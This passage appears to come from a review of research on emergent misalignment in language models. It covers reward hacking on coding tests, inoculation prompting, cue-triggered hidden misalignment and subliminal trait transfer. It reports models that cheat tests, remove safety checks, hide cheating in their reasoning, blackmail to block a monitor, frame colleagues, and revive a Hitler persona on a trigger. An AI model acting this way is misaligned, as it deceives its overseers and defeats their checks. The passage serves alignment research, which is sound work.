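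If w instead starts at 0.05, the RL derivative rises almost fivefold, to 0.038, while the SFT derivative rises only from 0.44 to 0.76. A small difference in the starting model can therefore matter much more in RL than in SFT. This matches the researchers' suggestion about why helpful-only o3-mini became more misaligned than the ordinary version, while the two versions of GPT-4o ended up about equally misaligned after SFT.

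The comparison is imperfect because the SFT and RL experiments used different models. Both versions of o3-mini also began at 0% on the misalignment test, so the test didn't detect whatever difference between them mattered. Safety training may have made the ordinary model write fewer bad answers for RL to reinforce. The failed health run would fit that explanation.

If the reward ignores the wording, R_M − R_H is above zero only when malice helps the model win.

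### Passing tests without solving the task

Programming tasks often have this kind of reward. The training system runs automatic tests on the model's program and rewards the model if the program passes, but a program can sometimes pass without solving the task.

Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that learned to cheat under a weak grader. By the end of reinforcement learning, it cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same kinds of tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

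The cheating model did differ from the comparison copy on narrower tests. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and it was more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Both tendencies grew during its training, while the comparison copy became less likely to make false claims about tools. Cheating didn't make the model more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended.

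These results resemble those of the GPT-4o model that learned through SFT to cheat on programming tests. By contrast, bad advice caused broad misalignment under both SFT and RL. In these four cases, the kind of text, not the training method, predicted the result, which favours the transcript hypothesis.

There are too few cases to settle this, and the SFT and RL experiments again used different models. The use of code in cheating can't fully explain the difference either, since the helpful-only model that proposed the "bad boy persona" had trained on insecure code. Insecure code can expose the person who asked for it to an attack, while a program that cheats on a test may have no obvious victim.

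### Uneven results in open models

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also became misaligned in other ways. The experiment used Anthropic's own models and training tasks, which outsiders couldn't examine. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt it with open models and described the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

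The experiments used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems chosen for their difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The testing system had three flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem.

The models learned about the flaws in two main ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the flaws but told the model not to exploit them. The other setting used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on invented articles or papers to give it particular knowledge or beliefs. These models trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the flaws, then on ordinary examples of following instructions. Their RL prompts didn't mention the flaws. A configuration error also produced a third setting that combined the two.

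The researchers then tested the models with the questions from Betley and colleagues, a second set of alignment questions, and two scenarios. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, with instructions to flag only clear bad intent and ignore confused or garbled answers.

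| Setting and model | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| SDF, Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
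| SDF, Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| SDF, Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| Combined, Olmo 7B, run 2 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| Combined, Olmo 32B, run 1 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| Combined, GPT-OSS-20B, run 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The overall score is the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because the original suite had six tests. Averaging the four rates would give a score 50% higher. The settings also aren't fully comparable, because the prompted rows come from runs that Golechha and colleagues singled out as especially misaligned, while the SDF rows cover every SDF run that learned to cheat. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone.

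Copies trained on the same tasks after the researchers had disabled the cheats provide a fairer comparison. In the SDF setting, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its comparison copy. The result for Olmo 7B was less certain, despite its high misalignment scores, because its comparison copy had also become more misaligned. In the combined setting, three of the four models became significantly more misaligned, but GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned.

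The results also varied greatly between tests. One model framed its colleague 71% of the time but gave bad answers to only 4.4% of the Betley questions. The model has a motive and an easy way to act on it in Frame Colleague, but mostly not in the general questions.

In Frame Colleague, the model gains from someone else's loss, as a player does in a zero-sum game. These models often chose to cause that loss even though they were trained on a reward that didn't require anyone else to lose. So if a model trained on Liar's Poker failed the same test, that alone wouldn't show that its zero-sum reward was the cause.

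The low rates on general questions may partly be due to the choice of models. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, its overall score rose by only about 4 percentage points, with little change on either set of questions. So in this model, SFT on a standard misalignment data set didn't clearly do more harm than RL on cheating.

Some of the misalignment appeared before RL began. After training on the documents about cheating, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B had significantly higher scores than their original versions, while the two smaller models didn't. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase.

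### When the reasoning doesn't match the answer

Golechha and colleagues also varied β, the strength of the drift penalty in GRPO-style training. With a stronger penalty, models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem even though the final program cheated. Later runs with more random seeds, and with a Qwen model, produced the same mismatch.

The researchers saw more misalignment when there was no penalty and the reasoning openly discussed cheating. They suggest that a model that cheats without mentioning it may have memorised a trick, which would be less likely to affect its other behaviour. This would fit the transcript hypothesis, since the reasoning is part of the transcript.

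The evidence for this is weak. Olmo 7B's overall score in the prompted setting was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02. The penalty also keeps the whole model closer to its starting point, which could reduce misalignment regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning. If the model's reasoning becomes misleading in general, graders may also find misalignment harder to detect.

### Frequent cheating without broad misalignment

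In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using RL alone, with no drift penalty. They provided no documents or hints about cheating, so the models had to discover it themselves. The training used a wide range of coding tasks, so no single memorised trick would work on all of them.

Both models learned to cheat often. GPT-OSS-120B frequently wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, whereas Kimi never explicitly wrote that it would cheat. Both also cheated more on some tasks unlike those in training, including some non-programming tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. On new tasks, though, they often stopped after trying the first trick they found.

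This habit did not develop into broad misalignment. The trained models scored close to zero on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The exception was Kimi on Monitor Disruption, a test it had sometimes failed before training too. Longer conversations with an automated auditor also showed little or no change.

The researchers then tried to make misalignment more likely by reversing inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt requests or permits bad behaviour so that the behaviour spreads less once the prompt is removed. The researchers instead added a prompt that forbade cheating and described it as a clear sign of a misaligned model. They reasoned that a model that cheated anyway would learn to defy instructions it associated with being good.

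The reward and the amount of cheating fell at first but soon returned to their earlier levels. After about 50 steps with the new prompt, the model cheated slightly more on one coding benchmark, and its other behaviour hadn't changed. In the transcripts that the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prohibition.

One limitation is that the model received the prompt after it had learned to cheat, so it may have been repeating a habit without taking the new instruction into account. The prompted models at AISI were told from the start not to exploit the flaws, and some did become misaligned.

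Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both became broadly misaligned when the same researchers repeated the original insecure-code experiment using SFT. Immunity therefore can't explain the lack of misalignment after RL.

### SFT and RL compared

RL with a grader that reads the answers is more like SFT than RL on automatic tests is, so the table lists the two kinds of RL separately.

| | SFT on bad answers | RL with a grader that prefers bad answers | RL on automatic tests |
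|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | Usually another model | The model itself | The model itself |
| Signal | Every token of a finished answer | A score that depends on what the answer says | A pass or fail that ignores any harm or dishonesty in the text |
| Role of the starting model | Ordinary and helpful-only GPT-4o became about equally misaligned | Helpful-only o3-mini became more misaligned than the ordinary version | It affects which ways of cheating the model discovers, and results differ between models |
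| Result | Often broad misalignment, after relatively few steps | Broad misalignment in many areas, after more steps | Anything from no broad misalignment to a clear increase, often on only some tests |

Training a model on its own text doesn't prevent misalignment. Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment just by scoring text its student wrote. Dubiński and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or a Qwen model's. When they tested it with the special prompt it had seen in training, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's.

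Habits learned through RL may also be harder to remove, even when they develop more slowly. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models learned to exploit loopholes in four training environments, and some of these habits transferred to other tasks in limited ways. In several cases, the habits persisted more when a model had learned them through RL than when it had copied them from another model through SFT.

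### Why the results differ

Documents about cheating are one possible reason the results differ. The RL-only experiment used none and found no broad misalignment, while AISI's highest misalignment scores came from models trained on them. The documents might teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of behaviour that people disapprove of.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests rejected correct solutions. The prompt hinted at how to pass anyway. As the model learned to cheat, its misalignment clearly increased, even though it hadn't trained on any documents. Runs in which it never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

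Documents made the problem worse, even when they described cheating favourably. Jose and Stastny trained other copies of the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These copies said more positive things about cheating than the original model did, but their misalignment rose before RL, mainly on Monitor Disruption, and rose further after it. Final scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

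That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine runs, and only one choice contains the four highest scores. If the documents had no effect, the probability of that result would be 1/126, or about 0.008.

Hints in a prompt might have a similar effect to documents, since the model also learns from them that a way to pass is cheating. But in the RL-only experiment, GPT-OSS-120B called its own behaviour cheating without becoming broadly misaligned, so a model can evidently recognise that it is breaking the rules without becoming hostile or deceptive elsewhere.

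The variety of tasks is another possible reason, but researchers disagree about its effect. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a few fixed flaws encourage memorisation, and that more variety would increase misalignment by forcing a model to learn a more general tendency. However, the RL-only experiment had more variety and produced less misalignment. One explanation considered in that study is that a model with many different tricks learns a collection of techniques, while one with a single trick may come to see itself as a cheater. Neither experiment varied the number of flaws while keeping everything else the same, so the question is open.

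Weak training could also explain some null results. The RL-only researchers had trouble finding good settings for Kimi. They also discarded the late part of the GPT-OSS-120B run because the model began to produce random tokens in a few answers. More training might have changed the outcome, as it did for some models trained on insecure code. But GPT-OSS-120B had already learned to cheat reliably, and the Llama runs normally lasted only 24 steps, so broad misalignment doesn't always require long training.

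The choice of model seems to matter most. GPT-OSS-120B showed little or no increase in misalignment in AISI's prompted setting and in the RL-only experiment, although the two differed in tasks and training. Misalignment increased more in Llama and Olmo 32B. Models that already reason at length before RL may be less susceptible. The o3-mini model that learned to cheat on tests would fit this explanation, but o3-mini also became misaligned when a grader rewarded bad advice, so extended reasoning does not always protect a model.

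According to the persona account, if a model can already imitate a programmer who cuts corners but is otherwise decent, RL may reinforce that character instead of a malicious one. In the toy model, the decent character would earn as much reward as the malicious one and start with much more weight. This might explain why cheating spreads to other coding tasks but not to advice about money or relationships. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing the starting characters and running the same RL.

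Published results may also overstate how often teaching models to cheat causes broad misalignment. One commenter on the RL-only experiment claimed that several earlier attempts to produce this effect had failed and were never published. However, standard tests can miss misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling the training data, so some null results may understate the effect.

### Rewarding good behaviour

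If RL on bad answers can make a model worse in unrelated situations, RL on good answers might make it better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), tested this at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with conversations in areas such as health, law and education. The reward favoured traits such as honesty about uncertainty, fairness and avoiding unnecessary risk. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

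The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on tests and mental health, among other subjects.

In a stricter test, the special conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on the general misalignment questions rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could have been due to chance.

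Some of the new model's better scores came from refusing requests. It refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models answered, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The improvement also held up fairly well when the researchers later trained the model on bad medical advice. Its score on the general misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that hadn't gone through this RL. That model hadn't gone through the usual RL either, so a long period of RL on any data might offer the same protection.

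Another of their experiments showed that the choice of reward mattered even when the prompts were identical. The researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This version did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward improved results on seven of them.

The two models wrote their own answers and the graders favoured different ones, so the models trained on different transcripts. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward can spread behaviour independently of the text a model trains on.

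## How the surrounding prompt changes what the same behaviour teaches

When two rewards lead models to write different answers, it is hard to tell whether the rewards or the answers caused a later difference in behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning allows a stricter comparison because researchers can keep the training answers identical and rewrite only the prompts. If bad answers spread misalignment regardless of the prompt, rewriting the prompts should not change how misaligned the model becomes.

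### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues' original experiment included a control that kept the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing vulnerable examples for a course on secure coding. The wording and the reason varied across examples. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. They suggested this was because the assistant's behaviour no longer implied bad intentions, since it was giving users the insecure code they had asked for instead of slipping flaws into their programs without telling them.

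Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with seven training runs of GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. The classroom requests limited broader misalignment without preventing the models from learning the task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on these requests wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original ones.

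This result counts against any version of the transcript hypothesis in which only the model's own words matter. It fits the broader version well, because a transcript also includes the prompt. It doesn't bear directly on the reward hypothesis, since neither training run used a reward.

### Inoculation prompting

Two teams independently turned this idea into a general method in October 2025. Both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, and the second is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). The researchers start with training data that teach something useful along with something unwanted. They add a short instruction to the prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, leave the answers unchanged, and fine-tune the model as usual. They then test the model without the instruction.

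Tan and colleagues demonstrated that the prompt changes what the same behaviour teaches, using mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on these answers, each with a different system prompt, and then asked them unrelated questions with a new system prompt that told them to be concise. The table gives the share of replies that showed one trait without the other.

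| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always write in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy trained with the neutral instruction learned both habits. The other two mostly learned only the habit their instruction hadn't mentioned, even though no training example showed capitals without Spanish or Spanish without capitals. The separation was sometimes weaker. For example, when the test prompt said only to be a helpful assistant, the copy trained with the instruction to respond in Spanish wrote capitalised English just 35% of the time.

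The same trick also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each. One contained insecure code, one contained the examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, and one contained unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each set caused much less misalignment with the added line than without it. The models kept their narrow habits. For example, they still wrote insecure code when the prompt didn't tell them to be evil.

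Changing the prompt between training and testing isn't enough to produce this effect. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model its code often contained a subtle error worked, but a nearly identical prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors failed. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, did much worse than relevant ones.

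Wichers and colleagues also tested whether the method interferes with useful learning. They trained a Qwen model on programs that passed the one test shown in the problem by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. They suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these programs without learning to cheat.

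### Why asking for a behaviour can limit its spread

Tan and colleagues propose that the added instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. SFT changes a model most when the model gives the training answer a low probability. If the prompt already makes a malicious answer likely, training on that answer changes the model little, so there is less pressure on the model to become malicious in general.

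The toy model of a helpful expert H and a malicious adviser M can put numbers on this. In the earlier example, the expert would give a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time and the adviser 8%, and with a starting weight of 0.01 for the adviser, training on it gave a derivative of about 0.44. Now suppose that a prompt calling for malice raises the adviser's weight to 0.9 before training begins. The answer's probability becomes 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.0721, and the derivative falls to

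0.9 × 0.08/0.0721 − 0.9 ≈ 0.10.

The classroom request would have a similar effect by giving the expert a good reason to write the flawed code, while leaving the adviser's weight at 0.01. If the expert and the adviser are now equally likely to write it, the derivative is zero. A prompt can therefore have this effect either by describing a bad character or by giving a decent character a reason to act the same way.

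Tan and colleagues found direct evidence that the effect depends on what the model already expects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told it was Alice and Spanish when told it was Bob, then trained it on more German answers. When the prompt for these answers was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German even as Bob, but when the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt didn't work without the first round of training, which had taught the model to expect German from Alice. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect, so the result isn't fully reliable.

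If surprise is what matters, prompts that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should be better at containing it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues measured this relationship in several settings and found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90, which means it accounts for between about a third and about four-fifths of the variation. The comparison included neutral and irrelevant prompts, so part of the correlation may just reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

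Some results don't fit this explanation. The Qwen model in the cheating experiment had no training in following instructions, and none of the prompts made it cheat beforehand, yet they still worked as inoculations. In another setting, three prompts made a model very sycophantic but did little to contain sycophancy. Small changes in wording also mattered more than the explanation suggests. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

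### Misalignment that waits for a cue

In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues raised the more serious objection that these prompts may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. They returned to the GPT-4.1 models trained on classroom requests and reworded the standard questions to sound as if they came from someone preparing class materials. The rate of misaligned answers rose from almost nothing to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with either wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

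Inoculation also left models misaligned under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models became misaligned again under some harmless system prompts, including one that described the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not misalign the original GPT-4.1 or a version trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already reported that a prompt about writing code could bring the misalignment back.

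The cues that bring a behaviour back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten copies with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, nine of them almost never gave the Hitler answers. With the training prompt restored, those nine gave the name nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only close variants of it revived the persona.

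A small extension of the toy model shows how this could happen. Let the adviser's log-odds be a in ordinary conversation and a + b when the inoculation prompt is present. Every training example contains the prompt, so each update raises a and b equally. Testing without the prompt measures only the change in a. A new prompt that resembles the old one, even if only in a few words, could bring back part of b.

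Hidden misalignment also occurs without inoculation. When Betley and colleagues reworded the standard questions to look like coding tasks, the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o trained on plain insecure code rose from about 20% to 65%. Inoculation can therefore be an improvement overall and still leave a model that passes the standard test but fails in some real conversations.

### Whose lies the model learns from

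The experiments so far mostly trained models on text from other sources. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether inoculation would leave less misalignment behind if a model trained on its own output, as it does in RL. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a system prompt that told them to give obviously wrong answers to trivia and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. A model learns very little from an unfiltered sample of its own output, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". This left 6,000 questions that both models had answered.

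They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one set of answers or the other, keeping the system prompt in place. Tests with that same prompt produced the misalignment rates given earlier, 11.6% after training on GPT-4.1's own lies and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The prompt asked for false answers only to trivia, so the model wasn't simply obeying it. The model trained on its own lies showed no misalignment when tested with similar but harmless prompts or with a prompt asking for correct answers.

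Both versions of GPT-4.1 went through supervised fine-tuning, with no reward. The ten-point gap between them therefore reflects the source of the text and doesn't measure what RL, or a competitive reward, would add.

Training other models on their own text was not a dependable remedy, since it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but not Qwen3-32B. The researchers also compared five sets of answers, ranging from the model's own text to text quite unlike it. Hidden misalignment grew as the text became less probable to the model being trained, which fits the idea that surprising text drives the spread of misalignment.

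Some evidence comes from RL experiments at Anthropic in 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues told models during training that cheating on the tasks was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. The models could still earn reward by cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the drop. But the models saw the prompt while writing their answers, so it could have changed their reasoning as well as the meaning of the cheating. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and ran SFT on the edited episodes, misalignment remained, especially in tests where the model acted as an agent.

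### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

Reasoning can supply the context that makes a bad answer look innocent. Dubiński and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason before it gave deliberately wrong trivia answers, and Qwen could say in its reasoning that the user wanted a wrong answer. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on the results. With the training prompt present, 3.1% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned after training on both the reasoning and the answers, and 6.3% after training on the answers alone. The rate was 18.4% with an earlier set that Qwen had written without reasoning. Removing the reasoning from the newer set raised the rate only to 6.3%, so some of the improvement must have come from other differences between the sets.

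Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, using something like inoculation in reverse. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so that only a program with a special case for that test could pass. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, and it did so 28% of the time.

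The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, chose honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats, partly by reading the answers themselves. This left 146 examples with honest programs. A copy of GPT-4o-mini trained on these examples with the original prompt cheated less than before. Another copy, trained on the same examples without the prompt, cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though the examples had been filtered by outcome.

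The reasoning that came before the programs probably explains this. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function to find the smallest of three numbers, and one test had the wrong answer. The model considered adding a condition to pass that test, but then wrote the correct function. Such reasoning is a natural response to the instruction in the original prompt, but training without that prompt teaches the model to reason this way unprompted, and it may act on that reasoning in another problem.

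Azarbal and colleagues considered whether the effect was instead subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that appear unrelated to it. Subliminal learning usually depends on the teacher and student being closely related models, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o cheated more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, which suggests that the visible reasoning contributed to the effect.

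Azarbal and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to delete the reasoning and train on the programs alone. One commenter on their post expected most of the increase to disappear in that case, and the researchers agreed that the test would be valuable. They measured cheating only on coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them, so the result is about reward hacking, not emergent misalignment.

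They add that training on honest programs without the prompt led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheating programs. But as another commenter pointed out, the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating. That made it a form of inoculation, which would have held the cheating down, so the comparison is less striking than it sounds.

The experiment shows that SFT made the model more likely to write a certain kind of reasoning, as we'd expect from the loss formula for any text in the training data. Turner, whose 2022 essay argued that reward is not what a trained model pursues, saw the result as support for his broader view that training strengthens the thinking behind an action as well as the action. But the experiment doesn't show that training strengthens whatever hidden process originally produced the text.

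### When the rules allow bluffing

None of these studies trained a model on a competitive game, so applying them to bluffing is an inference. Liar's Poker allows false bids. If the prompt states this rule, it gives a decent character a reason to do something that would otherwise look dishonest, as the classroom request does. Training on a bluff would then hardly favour a malicious player over a decent one, as in the earlier poker example.

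If so, training on the game should cause little misalignment in ordinary chat and more in settings that resemble the game, such as a negotiation where each side has private information or a question formatted as a bid.

Permission to bluff would probably give only narrow protection. Teaching a model to expect Spanish didn't stop it from learning to write in capitals, and permission to bluff might likewise do nothing to limit the effects of insults, or of lies about things the rules don't cover. The small Qwen model that told its opponent that scissors beats rock was misstating the rules, and permission to hide a hand wouldn't excuse that.

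Rules that merely allow a bluff may also be a weaker inoculation than a request for one. In social deduction games, a hidden player has to mislead the others, so the prompt should make deception less surprising there than in a card game where honest play is also an option. Developers could test whether the rules elicit bluffing by counting how often the untrained model bluffs under them. This check is useful because inoculation prompts don't always elicit the behaviour they are meant to. With training sets that cause emergent misalignment, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts often failed to elicit either the narrow bad behaviour or the broader kind, perhaps because the untrained model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

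Wichers and colleagues saw signs in two settings that inoculation weakens as training continues, possibly because the model starts to interpret the prompt differently. This is another reason for caution in self-play, which can run for a very large number of games.

A developer who trained a model only on the games it won honestly might also run into the problem that Azarbal and colleagues found. If the model privately planned lies during those games but never told them, training on those games could still make it more inclined to lie, particularly if the prompt no longer mentioned that lying was allowed.

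Researchers could test the main inference without RL by training three copies of a model on the same game transcripts, which would contain plenty of bluffing. The rules would permit bluffing for one copy, forbid it for another and not mention it for the third. Each copy would then answer the usual questions in an ordinary format and a game-like one. If permission works like inoculation, the copy whose rules forbade bluffing should show the most misalignment in ordinary chat. The RL-only study of cheating gives some reason to doubt this prediction, because adding a ban changed little. However, the models in that study had already learned to cheat by the time the ban was added.

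The wording of the rules also matters for the missing experiment on zero-sum rewards. If the zero-sum prompt allowed bluffing and the comparison prompt didn't mention deception, the zero-sum model might behave better simply because it had permission to lie. All the versions that involve deceptive text would need the same permission, or researchers could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the reward.

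## Misalignment passed on without harmful text

Most of the training data considered so far contains something wrong that a reader could find, such as a security flaw, bad medical advice or a plan to pass a faulty test. If misalignment can also spread through text that looks harmless, a developer who searches game transcripts for lies, threats and contempt could miss transcripts that pass it on.

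### Numbers from a misaligned teacher

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student model on these requests and answers. When later asked about animals, the student often shares the teacher's preference, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

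A model can also pass on misalignment through number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make a teacher model misaligned, had it write number sequences, and removed any recognisable traces of the prompt from them. A student model fine-tuned on the sequences gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time. When they added a penalty for moving too far in a direction linked to the trait, the rate fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

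The effect isn't reliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that it failed for a more complex trait, the belief that AI is superior to humans. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer is typically absent when training updates all of a model's weights, but can be strong with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, so their rates may not apply to full fine-tuning.

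### How a list of numbers can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from nearly the same weights. It considers only one small training step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out. The argument can be outlined with the update formula used earlier.

Let δ be the list of weight changes that turned the original model into the misaligned teacher. The student still has the original weights. If δ is small, the teacher and the student differ in how likely they find a text y by about

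log p_T(y) − log p_S(y) ≈ δ · g(y).

Here g(y) is the gradient of the student's log-probability for y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. SFT on y changes the student's weights by α g(y), which moves them along δ by an amount proportional to δ · g(y), the difference in log-probability. If the teacher assigns a text a higher probability than the student does, training on it moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about.

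Suppose that at some point in a list the student would write 7 or 3 equally often, while the teacher writes 7 in 60% of cases. Training on a 7 contributes log(0.6/0.5) = +0.182, and training on a 3 contributes log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. Over many lists by the teacher, the average is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ +0.020. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Each contribution is small, but on average they move the student towards the teacher.

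A student from an unrelated model has different gradients, so learning to write 7 more often might have nothing to do with becoming misaligned. In the earlier toy model, this student's malicious adviser might not prefer 7. Transfer is most consistent between models with a common origin. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites evidence that it can also happen between different models when the requests cover a broad range of subjects, but Liu and colleagues found it substantially weaker across models.

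They also proved a version of this result for a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt. For each number sequence, they measured how much more likely the biased prompt made it than neutral prompts did. This gap barely predicted the immediate effect of training on one sequence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated much more strongly with the student's movement towards the trait, at between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging within groups removes noise, which probably explains part of the increase, but the result is consistent with many small effects adding up.

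According to Askin and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer of a trait depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", on which teachers with different traits would differ. Most tokens contribute little to the transfer, because a biased teacher and an unbiased one would write the same thing.

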